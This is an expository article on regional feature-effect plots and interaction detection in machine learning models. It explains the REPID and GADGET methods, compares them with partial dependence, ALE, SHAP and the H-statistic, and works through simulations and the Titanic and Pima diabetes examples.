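# Regional feature effects and interaction detection in the work of Bernd Bischl, Julia Herbinger and Giuseppe Casalicchio

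## How interactions distort average effect plots

A feature effect plot shows how a machine learning model's predictions change with one of its input variables, or features. A bank might use one to see how predicted credit scores change with an applicant's age. The most common plots show a single curve, averaged over all the applicants in the data. This curve is easy to read, but it can hide differences between applicants. Age may raise the predicted score in one profession and lower it in another, in which case the average describes neither group. Statisticians call this an interaction, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

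Bernd Bischl's group at LMU Munich has proposed dividing the data into regions, defined by simple rules on the features, and plotting a separate average effect in each. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022), short for "regional effect plots with implicit interaction detection", does this for one feature at a time. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* presents GADGET, a more general method that handles several features together and works with other kinds of plot. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio released that paper as a preprint in June 2023. Marvin Wright and Thomas Nagler joined later, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research published the five-author version (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2024).

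Julia Herbinger and Giuseppe Casalicchio did most of the work on both REPID and GADGET. REPID's contribution statement credits both with the concept and method, Herbinger with the first draft, and Bischl with review and editing, funding and supervision. According to Herbinger's dissertation, *On Grouping and Partitioning Approaches in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Herbinger, 2023), Herbinger developed the idea and algorithms for GADGET, Casalicchio revised the mathematics, and Bischl and Casalicchio advised throughout. Bischl was also the dissertation's first examiner. The dissertation presents the two methods as successive steps in one programme that targets "misleading interpretations of global explanations due to aggregation".

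### Individual curves and their averages

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve belongs to a single observation, such as one loan applicant. Take that observation, leave everything about it unchanged except feature j, move j across a grid of values, and record the model's prediction at each. With f̂ for the fitted model and −j for all the features other than j, the ICE curve of observation i is

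f̂(xⱼ, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾).

Herbinger gives an example from the Titanic passenger list. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, predicted a 96.7% chance of survival for a 19-year-old woman in first class. Her ICE curve for age is high throughout and dips slightly at young and older ages. The curve for a 22-year-old man in third class is much lower. It is nearly flat at higher ages but rises steeply towards childhood.

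The partial dependence (PD) curve, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is the average of all n ICE curves at each grid point:

PDⱼ(xⱼ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ f̂(xⱼ, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾).

This formula combines every value of feature j with the other features of every observation, even when the combination is odd. It therefore averages over the marginal distribution of the other features, meaning their distribution regardless of j.

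Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) in 2020. ALE averages changes in prediction instead of predictions. It divides the range of feature j into intervals. For each observation in an interval, it computes the prediction at the upper boundary minus the prediction at the lower boundary, keeping the other features at their observed values. It averages these differences within each interval, adds up the averages from left to right, and shifts the resulting curve so that its mean is zero. Because each average uses only the observations in its interval, it is an average over the conditional distribution of the other features given j.

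SHAP dependence (SD) plots use Shapley values, a game theory rule for dividing a payout among players, to divide a model's prediction among its features. For every subset W of the features other than j, the rule compares the expected prediction when j and the features in W are known with the expected prediction when only those in W are known. The Shapley value of j is a weighted average of these differences, with weight |W|!(p − |W| − 1)!/p! for a model with p features. Each expected prediction averages over the unknown features, using either their marginal or their conditional distribution. The SD plot shows one point per observation, with the value of j on the horizontal axis and its Shapley value on the vertical. The plot has no average curve, so Herbinger and colleagues fit a smooth one through the points for GADGET.

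### A flat line made of steep ones

The GADGET paper uses a small simulation to show how badly an average can fail. Three features, X1, X2 and X3, vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The outcome is

Y = 3·X1 + X3 if X3 > 0,
Y = −3·X1 + X3 if X3 ≤ 0,

plus a little random noise. X2 plays no part. Herbinger and colleagues drew 500 observations and trained a small neural network on them. On 10,000 fresh observations it explained 94% of the variance in Y, so it had learned the rule well.

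For X1, an observation with X3 = 0.4 has the ICE curve 3·x₁ + 0.4, and one with X3 = −0.4 has the curve −3·x₁ − 0.4. Moving X1 from −1 to 1 changes every prediction by 6, upwards for about half of the observations and downwards for the rest. The PD curve averages the two groups. It equals ½·3x₁ − ½·3x₁ plus the mean of X3, so it is zero everywhere. The curve from the trained network was almost horizontal. Someone who saw only that curve would conclude that X1 is irrelevant, although the term containing X1 accounts for nearly 90% of the variance of Y.

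The plot for X3 is misleading in a less obvious way. Its PD curve is a straight line with slope 1, which suggests a modest and steady influence. However, each observation's individual curve jumps at X3 = 0 by six times that observation's value of X1. The curve jumps up by 3 for an observation with X1 = 0.5 and drops by 3 for one with X1 = −0.5, and these jumps cancel out in the average.

The ALE curve for X1 is also flat, because the local changes it averages have slope 3 for half of the observations in each interval and −3 for the other half. In the SD plot, the points form two crossing lines with slopes of only 1.5 and −1.5, since Shapley values split the interaction evenly between X1 and X3. A smooth curve through all the points is again flat, but the points themselves still show the two opposing effects.

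### Why parallel curves mean no interaction

A standard tool, the functional ANOVA decomposition, makes the cancellation precise. It writes the model as a sum of simpler functions:

f̂(x) = g₀ + Σ gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + … + g₁₂…ₚ(x).

Here g₀ is a constant and each gⱼ is the main effect of one feature, the part of its influence that does not depend on other features. The gⱼₖ are pure interactions between pairs of features, and further terms cover groups of three or more. If the features are independent, the terms are unique when each one averages to zero over each feature it contains. Correlated features require a weaker condition, which makes the terms computationally demanding to calculate. Herbinger and colleagues never calculate them, because their proofs only require that the decomposition exists.

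In the simulation, the main effect of X3 is x₃, the main effect of X1 is zero, and their interaction is 3x₁ or −3x₁, depending on the sign of x₃. The flat PD curve for X1 therefore shows its main effect correctly. More generally, Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023) show in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* that, under a suitable condition on the terms of the decomposition, a feature's PD curve equals its main effect plus the constant term. Aggregation bias is the mistake of reading this main effect as the feature's effect on individuals.

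The same decomposition shows what to look for in an ICE plot. Sort the terms of one observation's curve by whether they involve feature j:

f̂(xⱼ, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) = gⱼ(xⱼ) + cᵢ + Iᵢ(xⱼ).

The term cᵢ is the sum of g₀, the main effects of the other features and the interactions among them. It differs between observations but doesn't change with xⱼ. Iᵢ(xⱼ) is the sum of all interactions that involve j. If feature j has no interactions, Iᵢ is zero and every ICE curve is the same function gⱼ shifted up or down by cᵢ. The PD curve is then parallel to the ICE curves, so averaging preserves their shape. ICE curves can differ in shape only if the fitted model contains interactions involving j.

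Differences in height between ICE curves are harmless, but they can make the feature's effect look more varied than it is. REPID and the PD version of GADGET therefore subtract each curve's mean from that curve, which removes cᵢ. The remaining spread around the average is interaction-related heterogeneity, which both methods are designed to reduce. ALE doesn't need this step because cᵢ cancels when one prediction is subtracted from another for the same observation.

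### Extrapolation is a separate problem

Average effect plots can also mislead when features are dependent, because they evaluate the model at combinations of feature values that are missing from the training data. In a second version of the simulation, Herbinger and colleagues set X1 equal to X3 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 and kept the rule for Y unchanged. An observation with X3 = 0.8 now nearly always has an X1 between 0.3 and 1.3. Its ICE curve still runs down to X1 = −1, where the network had no similar training data and its predictions are unreliable. In Herbinger's plot of this case, ICE curves bend and swing in such regions, and the PD curve gives these swings the same weight as predictions supported by data. The network still explained 92% of the variance on new data, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

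ALE largely avoids this because it compares predictions only near observed values, but its curve can still be misread. In the correlated data, about 98% of the observations with X1 near 0.5 have a positive X3, so the average local slope there is close to 3. Near −0.5 it is close to −3. If the network had learned the rule exactly, the ALE curve would be V-shaped, while the PD curve of the same function would still be flat. The V describes the data well, but for any fixed value of X3 the effect of X1 is a straight line, so the ALE curve does not show what happens when X1 alone changes by more than a small step.

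The group warned about both problems before it proposed REPID, in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020), which reviews mistakes that people make with methods applicable to any model. Herbinger, Casalicchio and Bischl are among its authors, and Herbinger wrote the chapter on interactions with Casalicchio's support. On extrapolation, Molnar and colleagues advise analysts to test for dependence between features first, and not to rely on ordinary correlation alone, because it can be near zero for strongly dependent features. They add that even independent features can cause problems. If a feature has a few extreme values, an evenly spaced grid puts many points in the gap between them and the rest of the data, so they recommend using quantiles or randomly drawn observed values instead.

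They also caution against treating conditional methods as a simple fix. Averaging predictions over the conditional distribution, without taking differences as ALE does, mixes the effects of correlated features, so a feature the model never uses can appear to have an effect. Herbinger concludes that marginal methods are suited to auditing what a model does with its inputs, and conditional methods to learning about the data.

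The dissertation also counts extrapolation as a source of aggregation bias, because erratic predictions, like interactions, make ICE curves diverge. In practice, it is better to treat extrapolation and interactions as separate problems. The first simulation has independent features and almost no extrapolation, yet its PD curve is useless for judging a feature's effect on individual observations. More data in the sparse areas would fix extrapolation but would not reduce the bias caused by interactions.

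### What an ICE plot leaves out

The usual remedy for aggregation bias is to plot the ICE curves along with their average, as Molnar and colleagues recommend. In their simulation, which resembles the one above, one feature has the same effect on every observation, and its ICE curves all rise together. A second feature has a slope of 6 or −6 depending on a third. Its PD curve is almost flat, which could make it look irrelevant, but its ICE curves fan out in both directions and clearly show an effect.

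However, the fan does not identify the third feature, because an ICE plot shows only feature j on one axis and the prediction on the other. The values in x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾, which determine a curve's shape, appear on neither axis. In the X1–X3 example, a reader sees rising and falling lines but cannot tell that the rising ones belong to observations with a positive X3. Plotting the slopes of the curves shows where along the axis the slopes differ most, but it does not identify the third feature either.

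An analyst can colour the curves by one candidate feature after another. With three features this search is short, since colouring by X3 would separate the curves cleanly while colouring by X2 would leave the colours mixed. The search is harder with dozens of candidates, or when a curve's shape depends on two or three of them jointly, because then no single colouring separates the curves. A PD surface over two features can display their interaction, but the analyst has to choose the pair, and the surface cannot show interactions among three features. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic measures interaction strength and can rank the candidates, but as Herbinger and colleagues point out in the REPID paper, it does not show how an interaction changes the feature's effect.

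Molnar and colleagues suggested averaging the rising and falling curves in their example separately. Each average then represents its group accurately, but a user can apply the averages to a new case only with a rule that assigns the case to a group. REPID uses a decision tree to look for such a rule, and in the X1–X3 example GADGET finds it with a single split at X3 ≈ 0.

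## REPID: dividing one feature's effect into regions

REPID takes the ICE curves of one feature, j, and uses a decision tree to group observations whose curves have similar shapes. The tree may split on any feature except j. In GADGET's notation, the set S of features of interest contains only j, and the set Z of split features contains all the others, −j. Each group is a region, such as "women in third class", and its average curve is the regional effect of j.

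### How the tree grows

REPID starts from a fitted model, n observations and a grid of m values for feature j. It computes every observation's ICE curve on the grid and subtracts from each curve its own mean. Write f̂ᶜ(xⱼ, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) for the centred curve of observation i, and PDᶜ(xⱼ | A) for the average of the centred curves in a region A. The risk of the region is

R(A) = Σₖ Σᵢ [f̂ᶜ(xⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) − PDᶜ(xⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ | A)]²,

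where k runs over the grid points and i over the observations in A.

REPID starts with all observations in one region. For every numeric feature other than j and every possible threshold, it puts the observations at or below the threshold in one group and the rest in another. For a categorical feature, it tries every way of dividing the categories in two. It computes each group's average curve and adds the two groups' risks, then keeps the split with the lowest total and repeats the search inside each new region. The procedure follows CART, a decision tree algorithm, but compares whole curves instead of single outcomes.

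The tree stops growing when no split lowers the risk, or when it reaches a maximum depth or a minimum number of observations per region. Users can also set a parameter γ between 0 and 1, and a region splits only if the split reduces the risk by at least γ times as much as the split that created the region. With a small γ, the tree captures weaker interactions but has more regions to interpret.

In an invented example, four observations have centred curves that are straight lines with slopes 3, 3, −3 and −3, and the grid is −1, 0, 1. Their average curve is zero everywhere. Each curve is 3 away from the average at −1 and at 1, which adds 9 to the risk at each of these points, and adds nothing at 0. The risk is therefore 4 × 2 × 9 = 72. Splitting the rising curves from the falling ones reduces it to 0. Putting one rising and one falling curve in each group leaves it at 36 + 36 = 72, and splitting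 off a single rising curve reduces it to 48.

The example also shows a weakness of choosing one split at a time. Suppose the curve rises if two yes/no features have the same value and falls if they differ. Splitting on both features would separate the rising curves from the falling ones perfectly. But the first split, on either feature, leaves the risk at 72, so REPID stops before making the second.

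### Why the risk contains only interactions

Centring removes the constant cᵢ from each ICE curve and leaves only the main effect gⱼ and the interactions Iᵢ that involve feature j:

f̂ᶜ(xⱼ, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) = gⱼᶜ(xⱼ) + Iᵢᶜ(xⱼ),

where the superscript c marks a centred term. This is Theorem 1 of the REPID paper. The average curve in a region is gⱼᶜ(xⱼ) plus the average of the Iᵢᶜ(xⱼ). Subtracting it from an individual curve cancels the main effect, which leaves only the difference between that observation's interactions and the regional average. Theorem 2 states this result. A main effect therefore adds nothing to the risk, however large it is. Without centring, the tree would also split on features that merely shift predictions up or down.

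The interactions remain in the plot. Zero risk means that every centred curve in a region coincides with the regional average. In the example, the group of rising curves has zero risk because its members all share the same interaction, which is now part of that average. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) later built a more general method on this kind of agreement. It searches for regions where explanations that treat interactions differently, for instance by leaving them out or counting them in full, give the same result.

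### Ranking the interacting features

The risk reductions also measure interaction strength. If a region P splits into l and r, the interaction importance of the split is

[R(P) − R(l) − R(r)] / R(all data).

A feature's importance is the sum over all splits that use it. Adding up the importances of all features gives

R² = 1 − (total risk of the final regions) / R(all data),

the share of the interaction-related heterogeneity that the regions remove. (In the paper's prose, the general formula for R² lacks the "1 minus", but the formula for the regional version is right.)

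Herbinger and colleagues first tried this on 500 simulated observations with six independent features. The outcome was

Y = 0.2·x₁ − 8·x₂ + 8·x₂ (if x₁ > 0) + 16·x₂ (if x₃ = 0),

plus noise. The slope of x₂ is thus −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on x₁ and x₃, and the other three features play no part. They trained a random forest and ran REPID for x₂. The first split was on x₃, with an importance of 0.835. Both resulting regions then split on x₁, with importances of 0.074 and 0.066, or 0.14 together. The R² was 97.5%. For the exact formula, with both conditions true half of the time, x₃ would account for 80% of the heterogeneity and x₁ for 20%, so the forest's shares are close but tilt towards the stronger interaction.

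### Clustering curves before finding rules

*VINE* (Britton, 2019) grouped ICE curves before REPID did. It clusters curves with similar slopes, then fits a decision tree with a single split for each cluster to separate its members from all other observations. It then merges clusters whose splits use the same feature, the same direction and nearly the same threshold. Britton added the merging step because the right number of clusters was hard to choose.

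The weakness of this order is that a cluster may not correspond to any simple rule. Since VINE fits each rule separately, one observation can also satisfy several rules. When Herbinger and colleagues ran VINE on the six-feature simulation with two clusters, it divided the curves sensibly by x₃. When they started with five clusters, which VINE merged into three, two of the three still mixed curves of clearly different shapes. REPID avoids this mismatch because it only considers groups that a rule can describe, and its regions never overlap.

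VINE gives each feature an overall interaction score, based on the distance between its cluster curves and its PD curve, though it does not show how much each partner feature contributes. Herbinger and colleagues' further objection, that VINE does not quantify interactions, is therefore slightly too strong.

### Scores for pairs of features

Other methods skip the curves and give each pair of features a number. The best known is the H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, defined for features j and l as

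H² = Σᵢ [PDⱼₗ − PDⱼ − PDₗ]² / Σᵢ PDⱼₗ².

All PD functions are centred, and the sum runs over the observations. The numerator measures how far the joint effect of the two features differs from the sum of their separate effects. The denominator measures the size of the joint effect, which includes both main effects (Theorem 4 of the REPID paper). If a main effect shrinks while the interaction stays the same, H² rises.

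For features with almost no effect, the denominator is close to zero and H² can be large by chance. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, found this on a standard test function with ten features, five of them irrelevant. The H-statistic was highest for two pairs of irrelevant features and missed the only true interaction. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, found many false interactions on the same function with a random forest. Most disappeared when they dropped the denominator, but when they made two features strongly correlated, a moderate false interaction between those two remained even without it.

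Greenwell and colleagues proposed another index. They fix feature l at one value, compute the standard deviation of the PD curve of j, repeat this for the other values of l, and take the standard deviation of the results. They then swap the roles of j and l and average the two numbers. However, the standard deviation of a curve is the same whether the curve rises or falls. In the earlier example, where X1 has slope 3 or −3 depending on X3, the curve of X1 has the same standard deviation for every value of X3, so one of the two numbers is zero despite a very strong interaction. A large main effect can hide this problem by keeping all the slopes positive, which is why the index changes when main effects do.

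*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced SHAP interaction values, which use the Shapley rule to split each prediction into main effects and pairwise interactions. These values apply to single observations, so Herbinger and colleagues built a global index from them. For each pair of features that includes feature j, the index sums the absolute interaction values over all observations and divides by the total for all pairs that include j. The index excludes main effects but still depends on the correlation between features. In a model with the single interaction β·x₁·x₂ and features with mean zero, the SHAP interaction value is ½β(x₁x₂ + E[X₁X₂]), and the second term is zero only if the features are uncorrelated.

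### A test designed around the faults

To compare the four measures, Herbinger and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations of four features, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The outcome was the sum of all four features, the products x₁x₂, x₂x₃ and x₁x₃, and the triple product x₁x₂x₃, with a little noise. They fitted a linear model with these terms and measured how strongly x₂ interacts with each of the other features, repeating everything 30 times. By construction, x₁ and x₃ should have equal scores and x₄ should score zero, and on average all four measures gave this result. They then changed the simulation in three ways and checked whether the average ranking of x₁ and x₃ was still correct.

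| Change | REPID | H-statistic | Greenwell's index | SHAP interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of x₁ cut from 1 to 0.1 | correct | wrong | wrong | correct |
| All main effects cut to 0.1 and the x₁x₂ term doubled | correct | wrong | correct | correct |
| Correlation of about 0.9 between x₁ and x₂ | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |

The three failures of H² follow from its formula. In the original simulation, H² is 1/7, or about 0.14, for both pairs. Cutting the main effect of x₁ raises H² to 0.25 for x₁ and x₂ and leaves the other pair at 0.14. In the second variant, the values are nearly equal, at 0.99 and 0.94, although one interaction is twice as large as the other. Correlation increases the denominator for x₁ and x₂, so their H² falls to about half that of the other pair.

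Herbinger and colleagues designed these settings to expose faults they had already derived theoretically. REPID's success in every setting confirms the derivations but gives little indication of how often the other measures fail in practice. In another of their simulations, with three interactions of different sizes, the H-statistic ranked the interactions correctly on average, though its results varied more between runs than REPID's.

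The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the H-statistic, because the REPID experiments tested only its original version. Friedman and Popescu warned that this version need not reflect how much an interaction matters to the whole model. For that purpose, they suggested dividing by the overall variation of the predictions. This denominator is the same for every pair, so it cannot change the ranking, and using it would remove the first two errors in the table.

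### What Theorem 5 proves about correlation

REPID's correct ranking in the last row of the table follows from Theorem 5, which states that correlation between feature j and the other features does not influence the splits. An ICE curve replaces the observed value of j with each grid value, so the risk does not depend on which value of j each observation originally had. With the fitted model and grid fixed, shuffling the column of j among the observations would produce exactly the same tree.

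The theorem does not cover how the model was fitted. Friedman and Popescu point out that when features are strongly correlated, even an accurate model can contain interactions that are absent from the true relationship. REPID would report them, since it describes the model. Erratic predictions from extrapolation can also lead to wrong splits. The test avoided both problems because its linear model had the right terms and extrapolated well. The theorem also does not cover correlation among the split features, which Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge may affect the results.

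### Are the trees stable?

Decision trees have a reputation for instability, since small changes in the data can change the first split and therefore everything below it. An unstable tree would be a serious problem for REPID, because REPID uses the tree's regions to explain the feature's effect.

Herbinger and colleagues examined this in their most complex simulation, which had 2,000 observations of ten independent features. The feature x₂ interacts with five others, mostly nonlinearly. They drew new data 30 times and each time trained a generalised additive model (a sum of smooth curves, here with the correct interaction terms), a boosted tree model restricted to the correct interactions, a support vector machine and a random forest.

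REPID split first on x₄ in all 30 runs for all four models, with average thresholds between −0.03 and 0.01, close to the true value of 0. At the second level, it always split on x₈ for the additive model and the support vector machine. In the two regions at that level, it did so in 63% and 77% of runs for the boosted trees, and in 70% and 100% for the random forest. At the third level, x₃ was the most common choice everywhere, but its share fell as low as 63% in some regions.

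This is good evidence that the top of the tree is stable when one interaction clearly dominates. The lower splits are harder to judge, because every run changed both the data and the model. Some of the variation may come from differences in what the models had learned, as Herbinger and colleagues suggest. Rerunning REPID on resampled data with one model held fixed would separate the two causes, but they do not report such a test. The features were also independent, which made the task easier. When two split features are strongly correlated, splitting on either can reduce the risk by almost the same amount, so the chosen feature can change from run to run.

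In the same simulation, REPID detected only true interactions for the additive model and the boosted trees, while the H-statistic usually missed the interaction between x₁ and x₂ in the additive model. However, REPID occasionally assigned high importance to interactions with x₁₀, which has no influence on the outcome. The total risk for x₁₀ was so small that even a trivial reduction made up a large share of it. The H-statistic has a similar problem when its denominator is small. Herbinger and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum absolute reduction in risk before a split.

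### Age and survival on the Titanic

Herbinger and colleagues returned to the Titanic data for a real example. The data cover 891 passengers, and the random forest reached a balanced accuracy of 0.8. The PD curve for age falls until about age 20 and is flat afterwards. They allowed REPID at most three levels of splits and required at least 30 passengers per region. The most important interacting features were sex (0.28), passenger class (0.17) and fare (0.13), followed by port of embarkation (0.06).

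The regional curves differ greatly from the average curve. Women who travelled in first or second class, or who paid a high fare, had a high predicted chance of survival at every age, with a slight rise until 30. For women in third class with cheap tickets, the predicted chance fell with age. For men in second and third class, it dropped steeply between birth and the twenties, so boys' predicted chance was several times that of grown men.

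The R² was 0.64, so over a third of the heterogeneity remains inside the regions. The separate scores for class and fare should be interpreted cautiously, because the two are closely related and a split on one can stand in for a split on the other. The forest also used each passenger's title as a feature, including "Master", a title for boys. When an ICE curve sets a grown man's age to five, his title stays "Mr", so the steep part of the men's curves is partly extrapolation.

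In a second data set, on diabetes among 332 Pima women, the PD curve for skin fold thickness is flat on average, which misleadingly suggests no effect on the predicted risk. REPID split mainly on blood glucose, which had an importance of 0.29. Among women with high glucose, the predicted risk first rises with thickness and then falls. Among women with lower glucose and at most five pregnancies, it dips slightly until about 20 mm and then rises. The R² was only 0.49, so these regional curves are still rough summaries.

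Herbinger and colleagues released REPID as research code in R. *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024), which Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio co-authored, presents a Python package that also includes REPID's splitting procedure. Its example, a neural network that predicts hourly bike rentals, shows a drawback of treating each feature separately. Splitting the effect of the hour, first by working day, adds 18.7 percentage points to the share of the model's variance that the plotted curves reproduce. Splitting the effect of working day would add 5.5 points on its own, but adds nothing once the hour has been split, because both splits capture the same interaction. Separate REPID runs for the two features would count that interaction twice and describe it with two different sets of regions.

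## GADGET: shared regions for several features

Running REPID separately on ten features produces ten trees with unrelated rules, so a reader has no shared region in which to compare all ten effects. REPID also works only with ICE and PD curves, so it shares their extrapolation problem. Herbinger and colleagues designed GADGET to remove both limits. It grows one tree for a whole set of features and can use PD, ALE or SD curves.

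GADGET stands for "generalized additive decomposition of global effects". "Additive" refers to the ideal outcome, in which the chosen features have no interactions left within a region, so their joint effect there is the sum of their separate curves.

### A condition on individual effects

REPID's proof relies on one property of centred ICE curves: they contain only the main effect of feature j and its interactions. GADGET turns this property into a requirement, the local decomposability axiom. Write h(xⱼ, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) for the effect of feature j on observation i at the value xⱼ. The axiom requires that

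h(xⱼ, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) = gⱼ(xⱼ) + Iᵢ(xⱼ),

where gⱼ is the main effect of j and Iᵢ is the sum of all its interactions with other features, evaluated for observation i. Nothing that is independent of j may appear. The equation is slightly stricter than the proofs need. Derivatives and Shapley values contain these terms in differentiated or reweighted form, but the main effect is still the same for every observation with the same xⱼ.

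The risk of feature j in a region A has the same form as in REPID:

Rⱼ(A) = Σₖ Σᵢ [h(xⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) − h̄ⱼ(xⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ | A)]².

Here h̄ⱼ is the average effect in the region, i runs over the observations in A, and k runs over the grid points of feature j that lie inside A. As in REPID, only interactions contribute to the risk (Theorem 2 of the GADGET paper). With ALE and SD, each observation contributes a single term, at or near its own value of feature j.

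### One search for all features of interest

The user chooses the features of interest S and the split features Z, which may overlap. For each feature in Z and each possible threshold, GADGET divides the region in two and computes

Σ over j in S of [Rⱼ(left) + Rⱼ(right)].

GADGET keeps the split with the lowest total and continues as REPID does. Features outside S keep their global plots. An analyst can choose the two sets using subject knowledge, put every feature in both, or first select the interacting features with PINT.

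REPID is the special case of GADGET with S = {j}, Z = −j and centred ICE curves. The sum then has one term, and since the tree never splits on j, every region keeps all of j's grid points.

Shared regions can suit some features better than others. The algorithm adds raw squared deviations across features, so a feature whose individual effects spread ten times as widely counts a hundred times as much. The tree may then do little to reduce the interactions of features with weaker effects.

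In the PD version, splitting on a feature in S also lowers that feature's total risk even if its curves differ as much as before. A split at the median roughly halves the risk, because each region has half of the observations and about half of the grid points.

### Fitting PD, ALE and Shapley values to the axiom

GADGET-PD uses centred ICE curves, but it must centre them again after a split on a feature in S. In the X1–X3 example, above X3 = 0, the ICE curve for X3 is x₃ + 1.5 for an observation with X1 = 0.5 and x₃ − 1.5 for one with X1 = −0.5. The curves are parallel, so no interaction remains in that region, but the original centring would leave a gap of 3 between them, which would count as heterogeneity in the risk. Subtracting each curve's mean within the region turns both into x₃ − 0.5.

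GADGET-ALE estimates the derivative with respect to feature j from the local changes in prediction that ALE averages. These estimates need no centring, but sudden jumps are difficult to handle. A neural network learns a smooth function, so the jump at X3 = 0 becomes a steep slope on both sides of zero. After a split at zero, the steep derivatives remain in both regions and keep the risk high.

To deal with this, GADGET compares the standard deviation of the derivatives near the split point with that of the other derivatives in the region. If the first is at least twice as large, GADGET replaces the derivatives near the split point with random draws from a normal distribution that has the mean and variance of the others. This is reasonable if the true relationship has a jump, but it discards part of the fitted model's behavior, so the risk is computed from less variable derivatives than the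 model actually has.

GADGET-SD uses Shapley values. Herren and Hahn showed that the Shapley value of feature j contains its full main effect but only a share 1/(k + 1) of each interaction with k other features. A two-way interaction therefore has a weight of ½ and a three-way interaction a weight of ⅓.

These weights can become wrong after a split. In the X1–X3 example, the Shapley value of X1 is 1.5·x₁ for observations with a positive X3. In a region that contains only such observations, the slope of 3 is a main effect and should get full weight. But the plotted slope stays at 1.5 unless GADGET recalculates the Shapley values from the data in that region.

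The omission is more serious for X3 itself. Its original Shapley values still vary by 1.5·x₁ around their average on each side of zero, so a split on X3 would not appear to reduce X3's own risk. When a feature belongs to both S and Z, the exact version therefore recalculates Shapley values during the search for the best split, which can take a lot of computation.

### The X1–X3 example after one split

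Herbinger and colleagues applied GADGET-PD to the independent version of the example, with all three features in both S and Z. It made a single split, at X3 = −0.003. This removed 98.6% of the heterogeneity of X1 and 99% of the heterogeneity of the three features together. All the regional curves are nearly straight, so adding them gives a simple formula for the model in each region, up to a constant:

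| | Lower values of X3 | Higher values of X3 |
|---|---|---|
| True rule | −3·x₁ + x₃ | 3·x₁ + x₃ |
| GADGET-PD | −2.90·x₁ + 1.05·x₃ | 2.93·x₁ + 1.07·x₃ |
| GADGET-ALE | −2.89·x₁ + 1.26·x₃ | 2.92·x₁ + 0.98·x₃ |
| GADGET-SD, recalculated | −3.02·x₁ + 1.12·x₃ | 2.98·x₁ + 1.03·x₃ |

The global PD plot showed a flat line for X1, but all three versions recover slopes close to −3 and 3. The least accurate number is ALE's 1.26 for X3, perhaps because of the smoothed jump.

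The percentages come from measures that extend REPID's to several features. For a split feature z,

I_z = Σ over splits on z, Σ over j in S of [Rⱼ(P) − Rⱼ(l) − Rⱼ(r)] / Σ over j in S of Rⱼ(all data),

where P is the region before the split and l and r are the two regions after it. Adding up I_z over all split features gives the total R²:

R² = 1 − [Σ over final regions A, Σ over j in S of Rⱼ(A)] / [Σ over j in S of Rⱼ(all data)].

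In the example, I₃ equals the total R² (both are 0.99) because the tree has only one split. GADGET also reports an R² for each feature. The total can be high even when the heterogeneity of a weakly interacting feature has barely changed, so the per-feature values are worth checking.

### When to stop splitting

Theorem 3 of the GADGET paper states that if Z contains every feature that interacts with a feature in S, enough splits will reduce the risk to zero in every region. This guarantee means less on a finite data set, because a region with a single observation always has zero risk. The average effect there is that observation's own effect, so a tree could reach zero by splitting on a continuous feature of pure noise until each region held one observation. GADGET can also stop too early because, like REPID, it chooses one split at a time.

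GADGET's practical value depends on how much heterogeneity a few regions remove. Herbinger and colleagues recommend a maximum depth of 3 to 6 and a γ between 0.1 and 0.25. As in REPID, γ sets how large a split's improvement must be relative to the previous split's. Users can also stop splitting once the total R² reaches a target.

The best γ depends on the shape of the interaction. If an effect changes abruptly at a threshold, one split can remove most of the heterogeneity. In that case, Herbinger and colleagues suggest a γ of 0.1 to 0.2 so that weaker interactions can still produce splits. For smooth interactions, they expect the first split to reduce heterogeneity only slightly, and they warn that a very low γ would let the tree keep growing.

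That advice does not suit every smooth interaction. Suppose the prediction is x₁·x₂, with both features independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and GADGET-PD splits the effect of x₁ by x₂. The first split, at x₂ = 0, removes 75% of the heterogeneity, and eight equal regions would leave less than 2%. But each new split reduces the risk by only an eighth as much as the split above it, so any γ above 0.125 stops the tree after one split, leaving a quarter of the heterogeneity.

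### Strong correlation can change the first split

To study correlation, Herbinger and colleagues returned to the X1–X3 example and made X1 a weighted mixture of X3 and independent noise. They varied the weights to produce correlations of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. In each of 30 repetitions, they drew 1,000 observations and fitted a neural network and a generalised additive model with the correct terms. All three features were in both S and Z, and γ was 0.2.

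Up to a correlation of 0.7, every version of GADGET split only on X3, whichever model was fitted. At 0.9, the first split for the neural network was on X3 in 100% of runs with ALE, 97% with SD and 70% with PD, and on X1 in the rest. The thresholds also varied more with PD and SD than with ALE. For the additive model, the only error was in one PD run.

The network's mean squared error again did not indicate a problem, since it was lower at a correlation of 0.9 (0.104) than with independent features (0.152).

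These results are consistent with REPID's Theorem 5, in which Herbinger and colleagues proved that the splitting formula contains no covariance term. The ICE curves used in the formula still include the network's unreliable predictions for feature combinations missing from the training data. The additive model was more reliable because its correct terms also hold outside that data.

The joint search adds a second difficulty. REPID never splits on the feature whose effect it explains, whereas here GADGET could split on X1 while explaining X1. At a correlation of 0.9, X1 and X3 have the same sign in about 89% of observations, so a split on X1 near zero creates almost the same groups as a split on X3. Small prediction errors can then determine which of the two features GADGET splits on.

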